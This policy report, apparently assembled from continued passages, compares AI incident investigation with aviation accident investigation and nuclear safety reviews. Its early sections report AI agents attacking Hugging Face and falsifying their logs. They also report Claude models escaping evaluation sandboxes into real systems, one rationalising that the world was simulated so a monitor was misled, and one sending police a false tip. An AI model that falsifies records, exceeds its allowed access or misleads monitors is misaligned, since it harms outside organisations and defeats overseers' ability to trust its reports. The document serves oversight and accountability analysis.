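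The agents also practised falsifying their own records, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent successfully made it look as though it had run a different command. The team found only small, easily spotted cases and saw no sign of a successful large-scale deception. But investigators of AI accidents depend heavily on logs, and the agents under investigation had been learning to change them.

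Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board for the main week. They could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted some of the rest. A single transcript could run to many millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

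The investigators found that the AI assistant made errors, missed the most important findings and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's actions were plainly malicious. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. They believe careful human researchers would have done better with enough time, but no human team could have read so much material in six days.

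### California, Brussels and the missing framework

California found that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, and by the end of November, about four months after the breach, the AI Office had opened an investigation, which Fischer and Presta reported.

The breach also gave OpenAI a strong reason to assess its framework under the EU code. The code does not require the company to publish the assessment, so OpenAI may have done one without saying so.

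OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to both the breach and Astra, a model then approaching the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. She also reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Because the two causes coincided, it is hard to say whether the breach alone would have led to a rewrite.

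OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by late November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, is the closest thing to it and describes several changes in practice. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has introduced safety cases. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of models try to break out of the training systems.

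These changes cover the right stage of development. The main model in the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review just before release would not have caught it. The governance is less certain, because OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but it is unclear when that review is required.

A post is also a weaker commitment than a framework. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but it would have to argue that a promise in a blog post was part of that framework. The EU and Californian deadlines for a new framework start only once OpenAI has adopted it, so OpenAI has no deadline for rewriting it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which concerns how models should behave, not the framework.

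### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether something similar had happened in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the real internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the access.

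Within three days of another company's disclosure, Anthropic had found break-ins that neither it nor the victims it contacted had known about. This is a strong argument for disclosing accidents quickly. The EU code's trigger for accidents involving similar models could have led Anthropic to assess its framework, but it would not specifically have required a search of old test records, which turned out to be more urgent.

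In August, while collecting transcripts for a METR investigation, Anthropic noticed a group of runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The prospect of outside scrutiny had therefore improved Anthropic's own review before METR's investigation began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious as the four it already had. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could do this, and that the January incident still went unnoticed until August.

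Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because a misconfigured test had given Claude internet access when Claude had been told it had none. By September it no longer accepted the models' accounts of what they believed.

Anthropic based the change on several methods, including a closer reading of the models' written reasoning, analyses of their internal activity, and experiments that reran parts of the incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public registry while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence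 was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpretations that would let it continue.

The first explanation implied that the main fix was better network settings, while the second implies that training should change too. A company that had filed one report in July and closed the case would have fixed only part of the problem. SB 53 allows this, but the EU code makes it harder by requiring follow-up reports.

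Anthropic's work also raises a doubt about OpenAI's reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model's actions had no real consequences. Other safeguards would have caught it, including a live system that blocks dangerous actions. Developers that plan to rely on monitors should test them on cases where a model's own reasoning has led it to a false conclusion.

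On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out rules for cyber evaluations by its own staff and outside partners. By default, the tests must run without internet access, and someone must verify this before each test begins. Anthropic had already resumed its external cyber evaluations.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. Claude used a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

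Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent one form to the Philadelphia police. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages and had reached one about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it.

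The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives the date Anthropic told them as 8 October, after it had completed technical checks. Anthropic and the police met on 8 October, which may explain the difference.

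| Incident | Event | Developer finds it | Developer tells those affected | Developer tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

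The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only the last nine days. To shorten the first 72, a rule would have to require developers to check, soon after each test, what their models did on live websites.

The nine-day delay is harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic had taken three days to notify organisations about much more serious intrusions. It may have wanted to be sure of the facts this time, but it could have sent the police a short warning first and the details later. A detective would want to know about a false witness statement before the company finished its analysis.

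Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit, said that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Ghaffary mentions no deadline for the notice.

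### Investigation by consent

Some readers of the outside report on the Hugging Face breach thought OpenAI had received too much credit for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the investigation's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gets. The commenter wanted legislation to require such access and editorial independence after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not grant them voluntarily.

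METR had asked for more access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a thorough inquiry would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. At OpenAI they interviewed staff and had most of the records, but they could not run the main model or study its training.

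OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the public version, while the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

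More seriously, the investigators admit in a footnote that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by concern that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. Still, even an honest investigator who depends on future invitations has a reason to be lenient, and a better contract for one investigation would not remove that reason.

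There is also a good case in the review's favor. The team published 28 days after signing its agreement, while the accident could still influence what other companies did. OpenAI gave the team unedited reasoning that competitors would want to read, replaced inadequate data when the team complained, and raised the team's computing limits tenfold. The report includes many details that embarrass the company. METR also thinks narrower first investigations can be useful because they establish basic facts quickly.

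This is a convincing defence of a first investigation, but it does not show that a company should decide whether a deeper one follows. In September, Anthropic agreed to wider terms, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for staff to share confidential information. METR initially has eight weeks, and any extension needs the consent of both sides. These terms are an improvement, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a less willing company could offer two days or no time at all.

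A review that needs the company's consent also depends on the company to disclose that there is something to investigate. In September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. On 28 July, OpenAI had acknowledged the use of various public services and a small number of accounts, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. These statements could both be true, since agents can use a site without breaking into it, but the public had no independent way to check.

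Others have sought answers without OpenAI's agreement. Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe of the company in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the breach, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's reply that the lawsuit is "completely without merit". A senator and a court can ask questions that OpenAI did not choose, though neither is likely to have METR's skill at reading a thousand transcripts. With the notice that OpenAI wants Congress to require, the authorities would know when to start asking questions, but OpenAI would still decide whether to let in independent experts.

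## Accident investigation and urgent safety orders in aviation

Governments long ago settled in treaties and statutes whether outsiders investigate a crash, what period they may examine, and what questions they may ask, so the airline cannot decide these matters. Most governments also keep the investigator separate from the regulator, and each reviews accidents in its own way. An investigation board usually takes a year or more to establish why an aircraft crashed and can only recommend changes, whereas the regulator can change the rules for a whole type of aircraft overnight, based on whatever evidence it has.

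### The international rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective is to help prevent similar accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Seeking blame can make prevention harder, because people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet and an investigator looking for a culprit may stop after finding one.

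The lead country must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident, though it may keep that report confidential. It must publish the final report as soon as possible and, "if possible", within 12 months, as ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A country that needs longer publishes an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to the flow chart in IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). Annex 13 has no penalty for a late report.

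Before publication, the lead country sends a confidential draft report to the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. They have 60 days to comment, according to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023). The lead country must then either amend the report or attach their comments, so readers should be able to see any objections it did not accept.

### What an airline must report and preserve

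In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. The federal rules in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The rules define an accident as a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft that occurs between the time people board for a flight and the time they get off.

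The same duty covers a list of serious incidents, even if nobody was hurt. The list includes a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. It also includes several near misses. For example, an airline must report that its aircraft landed on a taxiway, or that its crew had to act at once to avoid hitting another aircraft that had strayed onto the runway.

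Most of these entries describe events that an airline can recognise without assessing risk, such as a landing on a taxiway, and whose occurrence is hard to dispute. The EU code's trigger for near misses, by contrast, depends on the developer's judgment. The drawback of a list is that somebody has to know in advance which events to include, and aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from.

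After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly conceals or removes part of the aircraft can go to prison for up to 10 years. OpenAI had no comparable duty to preserve evidence when it erased its agents' messages in July 2026.

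A legal duty to preserve evidence does not help if the equipment automatically erases it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone switched it off.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB deals with about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* divides the work into five stages: the decision to investigate, fact-gathering on site, analysis, the final report, and a campaign to get the recommendations adopted. The stages overlap, and the NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, longer than the Annex 13 target. Major cases end with a vote by the board's members on the probable cause, any changes to the staff's draft, and the recommendations, according to NTSB guidance (2024).

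The agency has fewer than 100 investigators for these cases, so most get much less attention than a large crash. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* quotes a regional manual whose criteria for choosing the level of response include whether a celebrity was on board. Officials told the reporters that they prioritize events likely to produce industry-wide recommendations.

The NTSB supplements its staff by making other organisations "parties" to an investigation. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the rest, typically the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, they must send technical experts and may not send lawyers. The experts report to the NTSB while helping to gather facts, and they check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. Parties may propose their own findings,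 which the NTSB places on the public record.

The NTSB's party process lets a manufacturer help investigate its own product while it may be facing lawsuits worth billions. *Fly By* questions the NTSB's independence for this reason, and RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended ways to strengthen the process. The argument for keeping it is that the engineers who built a new flight control system know it best. The NTSB could not hire enough specialists to replace them, and an investigation without them would be slower and more prone to error.

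The arrangement is tolerable because the NTSB sets the terms. Its guidance for parties describes participation as "a privilege" that "confers no rights" (NTSB). In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation with journalists. OpenAI, by contrast, set the terms for METR and Redwood Research.

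The U.S. Code also gives the NTSB powers it can use when people do not cooperate. Its staff can enter accident sites. It can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena if somebody disobeys. It can also publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment.

### Independence from the regulator

The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so it may be partly at fault for a crash. Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* explains that regulators may become part of an investigation. In 1974, Congress therefore separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Ansari (2026), who draws lessons from aviation for AI in *Beyond Training*, also wants operators, regulators and investigators to be separate institutions.

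The U.S. Code protects the independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. The President appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have relevant expertise. The President may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". The board sends its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may demand to review its testimony before it goes to Congress.

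These protections may be weaker in practice than on paper. In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman, who then sued to get his position back. If a president can dismiss members at will, a board may hesitate to criticise a regulator the same president appointed.

### Recommendations and the duty to reply

The NTSB cannot impose its conclusions. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." However, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it, or refuse. The reply must include a timetable if the department accepts and reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.

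The department must also report to Congress every year on the recommendations about airlines that it has not finished carrying out and those it has refused. It must explain why it missed any of its own deadlines.

The Department of Transportation (2026) tightened its internal procedure for handling NTSB recommendations on 28 July 2026, replacing an order from 1994. Urgent recommendations now require a reply within 30 days. The FAA and its sister agencies must meet the NTSB at least quarterly to review open recommendations, and must tell the department's leadership about serious disagreements, including those over the cost of a new rule. The order's wording is less encouraging where it asks agencies to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation", because the statute refers to a refusal and the new phrase makes an agency's decision not to adopt a recommendation sound like an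 obstacle it faces.

A duty to reply to a recommendation does not guarantee a change. In 2018, for example, the NTSB recommended cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, on both new and existing aircraft. Five years later, the FAA proposed a rule that covered only new aircraft. In May 2024, four months after the NTSB lost the recording from the Alaska Airlines flight, Congress ordered airlines to refit existing aircraft.

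The NTSB can move faster when the danger is clear. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Forty-one days later, long before it could determine the cause, the NTSB urged the FAA to stop helicopters from using the route while airliners were using certain runways. The FAA announced restrictions within days.

### Why the reports stay out of court

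No part of an NTSB accident report may be used as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. This rule is meant to let the board name a cause without deciding who pays, and to give companies less reason to dispute the report's wording.

The bar covers the board's conclusions more clearly than the facts behind them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) applies it to the report that contains the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are separate from that report, and litigants regularly argue about which material belongs to which. In one such case, Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech, a federal court struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

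Victims' families can still sue, but they need their own experts and may have to wait. Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* reports that litigants cannot get access to the wreckage and recorders until the NTSB has finished. This delay burdens people who have lost a relative. The rule does not protect anyone from prosecution, because the FBI or local police take the lead if the crash turns out to be a crime.

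### Emergency airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order from the FAA about a type of aircraft, engine or part. The FAA may issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers the same condition likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive specifies what owners must inspect, repair or change, and by when, and it is illegal to fly an aircraft that does not comply.

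The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before it issues an airworthiness directive. In an emergency it can skip that step and send the directive straight to aircraft owners, who must comply as soon as they receive it. The FAA later publishes the directive in the Federal Register and can invite comments then. Emergency updates to the EU code were meant to follow a similar sequence.

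The FAA issued an urgent safety order on 6 January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft. The order grounded about 170 aircraft of the same configuration until the airlines had inspected them. The FAA did not need to know the cause before acting, and it had not yet learned that the panel's retaining bolts were missing. The NTSB adopted its final report on the accident in June 2025.

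### The Boeing 737 MAX: the first crash and the directive

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8, a new version of an old design. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier versions, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

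In a near miss the day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and fought the same nose-down commands. They landed safely after cutting electric power to the trim (the system that adjusts the tail to hold the nose up or down). Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the most important symptoms and the step that had saved the flight. The airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning.

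On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual. Under these instructions, if a faulty sensor caused repeated nose-down commands, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant switching off the electric trim. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing explained to airlines a few days later.

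### The internal estimate

In December 2018, FAA staff used a standard risk method to estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if its software was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a hearing of the House Transportation Committee.

The estimate implied a low risk over any few months, because the crashes would have been spread over decades. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, which works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 aircraft were flying that winter, or about 100 aircraft-years in four months. On these rounded figures, the chance of another crash before the spring was about 1 in 100. An official could have read the estimate as a reason to fix the software soon, without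 thinking that the next few months were especially dangerous.

The estimate itself was weak. The whole fleet had built up perhaps 200 aircraft-years or fewer when the first aircraft crashed. A crash so early should have made the FAA doubt a model that expected one in 9,600 aircraft-years, even though a single accident is weak evidence for a rate and could have been bad luck. The estimate also depended on how reliably pilots would respond to the fault, and the crash had just shown that this was uncertain.

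### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, killing 157 people. A sensor had again fed MCAS false data. The pilots switched off the electric trim, as the directive instructed, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

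China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union's regulator followed a day later. The FAA at first said it saw no basis for a grounding because it had no data showing that the two crashes were related. It ordered a grounding on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site suggested that they were. The order stayed in force for 20 months.

The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, while the other regulators wanted evidence that it was safe. The FAA's approach was a poor rule after a new model had crashed twice in less than five months, both times shortly after take-off. It has some merit in ordinary times, since a regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion will sometimes strand passengers unnecessarily.

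| Date | Investigators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 crashes, and Indonesia opens an investigation. | |
| 7 November 2018 | | The FAA issues its emergency directive. |
| 28 November 2018 | Indonesia publishes its preliminary report. | |
| December 2018 | | FAA staff estimate about 15 further crashes. |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian 302 crashes, and Ethiopia opens an investigation. | |
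| 11–13 March 2019 | | China, the EU and then the FAA ground the MAX. |
| 4 April 2019 | Ethiopia publishes its preliminary report. | |
| 26 September 2019 | The NTSB makes recommendations on certification. | |
| 25 October 2019 | Indonesia publishes its final report. | |
| 18 November 2020 | | The FAA lifts the grounding and requires new software. |
| December 2022 | Ethiopia publishes its final report. | |

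Indonesia met both Annex 13 targets, the second with four days to spare. Ethiopia took more than three and a half years to produce its final report, and the NTSB complained that the report linked to an outdated version of the American comments instead of attaching the current one. The international rule produced useful facts within a month in both cases, but it could not force a government to finish on time or to publish objections properly.

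### What the emergency review got wrong

The FAA acted three weeks before the preliminary report came out. Its speed was not the problem, because an early warning to pilots was better than none.

The FAA mistakenly accepted an assumption that the crash had called into question. Boeing had designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction as a familiar trim problem and switch off the trim, and the directive relied on the same reaction. In September 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots responded when a faulty sensor also set off several other alarms at once, as happened on both flights. A pilot with a shaking control column, a speed warning and an altitude warning may not recognise the malfunction as a trim problem.

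The FAA reviewed the emergency procedure when it needed to review the aircraft's design. The aircraft could fly again before anyone explained why one faulty sensor could repeatedly push its nose down. OpenAI's review of its outage in early July 2026 was too narrow in the same way.

The FAA also set no date for reviewing the directive. It called the directive an interim measure, but it did not have to reconsider whether the MAX should be flying after either the preliminary report in November or the estimate in December. An official who acts on very little evidence will often be wrong, and can be forgiven for it. But the directive could easily have required the FAA to confirm, change or withdraw it within, say, 30 days of the preliminary report.

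The FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft was easier to defend in November than in December, once the agency's own staff had produced the estimate. Its defenders can fairly say that in November the agency expected a software fix within months, and that grounding several hundred aircraft after one crash would have been unusual when there was a known procedure for the fault.

### The review of certification

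Several bodies examined whether the FAA should change how it approves aircraft, a question neither crash investigation was designed to decide. The FAA invited nine foreign regulators and NASA to join a technical review led by a former NTSB chairman. In October 2019 the group reported that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development, and that information had not reached everyone at the FAA who needed it.

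The House Transportation Committee spent 18 months on its own investigation, with access to internal documents, and in September 2020 criticised both Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's oversight. The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the committee thought this had gone too far. However, a panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that delegation should continue, with improvements.

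Congress mostly sided with the critics, and in December 2020 it passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA, tightens control over delegated work, and orders a new review of assumptions about pilots. The law came 26 months after the first crash, which seems long, but legislators had time to be thorough because the grounding had removed the immediate danger.

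### Protected reports of near misses

The crew that survived the MCAS fault on 28 October 2018 had information that could have saved 189 people, but it did not reach the people who needed it. An earlier failure to pass on safety information led the United States to set up a reporting system for near misses.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

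The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may telephone the reporter for more details.
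3. NASA removes the name and other identifying details, and returns a receipt that proves the person filed a report.
4. If the event shows an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymous report goes into a public database.

The FAA may not use reports filed with NASA to punish people, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers some other way, if the person filed a report within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has not committed another violation in the past five years. Confidentiality alone would give pilots little reason to report, but the waiver makes reporting in their own interest, and NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

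NASA does not verify the reports it receives, and reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about a hazard may only mean that more people have heard of it. Several American pilots reported unexpected nose-down movements on the MAX after the Lion Air crash, and one called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Those movements occurred with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate, so the reports did not describe the fatal fault. The complaint about the manual was right, but it did not lead to a grounding.

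Someone must also study the data. After the 2025 collision near Reagan National, the NTSB found that the FAA already had records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come fairly close to each other there, including 85 when they had come very close.

### Whether investigation reduces accidents

Flying has become much safer during the decades in which countries have investigated crashes this way. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. But engines, navigation, weather forecasts and training also improved, and there is no country that left its crashes uninvestigated to compare against, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement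 came from investigations.

The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, even though it cannot order them to. This rate does not show whether the recommendations work. It counts rewording a checklist the same as redesigning a fuel tank, and the board may sometimes recommend what it expects recipients to accept. The rejected recommendations can also be the expensive ones that would have saved the most lives.

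Individual cases give somewhat better evidence because one can trace the steps. The TWA crash of 1974 also led the FAA to require an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and such crashes became much rarer among large American airliners. The alarm already existed, so the FAA might eventually have required it without the crash.

In a statistical study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) found that an airline's safety improved after accidents, whether its own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. It did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger, even though those could have ended just as badly. The study does not separate the effect of the official investigation from the shock of the accident. Still, it suggests that airlines learn from each other's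 accidents, but learn little from the less obvious near misses unless somebody explains how close they came to disaster.

The NTSB also investigates crashes of small private aircraft, but their fatal accident rate has fallen far more slowly than that of airlines. The comparison is rough, but the difference may be partly because airlines have training departments, maintenance programmes and visits from a regulator to help them act on safety recommendations, while the owner of a single-engine aircraft may never read them.

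## Ten-year safety reviews in nuclear power, and the special reviews after Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have far fewer accidents to learn from than aviation investigators. Reactor cores have melted at very few commercial plants, most notably at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Regulators cannot wait for another such accident to find out which plants have weaknesses, so many countries re-examine every plant about once every ten years, including plants that have never had a serious problem. They also conduct special reviews after a major accident somewhere in the world.

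### What a periodic safety review covers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international safety standards for nuclear power, explains the method in its guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013). The guide divides the review into 14 "safety factors" so that an operator cannot leave out an awkward subject.

| Area | Safety factors |
|---|---|
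| The plant | Design; actual condition of the equipment; proof that the equipment would work in an accident; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Whether the plant withstands a set list of accidents; how probable severe accidents are; hazards such as fire, flood and earthquake |
| Experience | The plant's own safety record; lessons from other plants and from research |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
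| Environment | Radiological effects on the surroundings |

The operator and the regulator first agree on the scope of the review and the standards it will use. The operator then compares the plant with current standards, factor by factor, and records strengths and shortcomings. It next considers all the findings together in a "global assessment", because several weaknesses that look minor separately may be dangerous in combination. Finally, the operator proposes improvements with dates, and the regulator judges whether the review and the proposals are good enough for the plant to continue running.

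The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) requires operators in the EU to reassess each nuclear installation at least every ten years "under the regulatory control of the competent regulatory authority". The reassessment must ensure that the plant complies with its current design basis, meaning the conditions its designers planned for, and identify further improvements in light of ageing, experience, research and newer international standards. These two aims correspond closely to adherence and adequacy in the EU code for AI. However, the AI Office may never see assessments made under the code, whereas the nuclear regulator controls the reassessment.

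The directive also sets an objective for new plants, which is to avoid large releases of radioactive material and early releases that would leave no time for emergency measures. Operators of older plants must use the same objective as a reference and make whatever improvements are "reasonably practicable". An older plant does not have to match a new one, but its operator has to explain the remaining difference.

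France's 32 oldest reactors share a basic design, so the regulator reviewed their common questions once and in February 2021 set conditions for running them beyond 40 years. Each reactor then has its own review for matters that depend on its site and condition. A developer with one safety framework and many models could divide its reviews in the same way.

### Why ten years

Over ten years, standards and technology change, parts wear out, and many small modifications add up. If the interval were much longer, few people who worked on one review would still be there for the next. Ten years is still long compared with the five-year safety reports that chemical plants submit, or the two-year review planned for the EU's AI code. The interval is tolerable for reactors because their physical design changes slowly, but an AI company would have withdrawn its products long before a ten-year review.

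Even for reactors, a ten-year interval is safe only because other checks run in between. The IAEA says the periodic review complements routine and special safety reviews and does not replace them. The periodic review can also support a decision to extend a plant's life. This question is now common, as about a third of the world's operating nuclear plants had run for more than 40 years by August 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

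### The American alternative

The United States does not require a ten-year review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. When it considers a renewal, the NRC looks mainly at how the operator will manage ageing, and largely assumes that continuing oversight will deal with other safety issues. NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant. The agency grades the problems they find by colour, from green to red, and inspects a plant more heavily as its results get worse.

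The argument for this system is that a regulator should deal with a problem when it appears rather than wait for a review that may be eight years away. Operators also get more certainty about costs. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, the agency must usually show that a new requirement for an existing plant brings a substantial safety benefit that justifies its cost. It can skip the cost test when the change is needed for adequate protection of the public.

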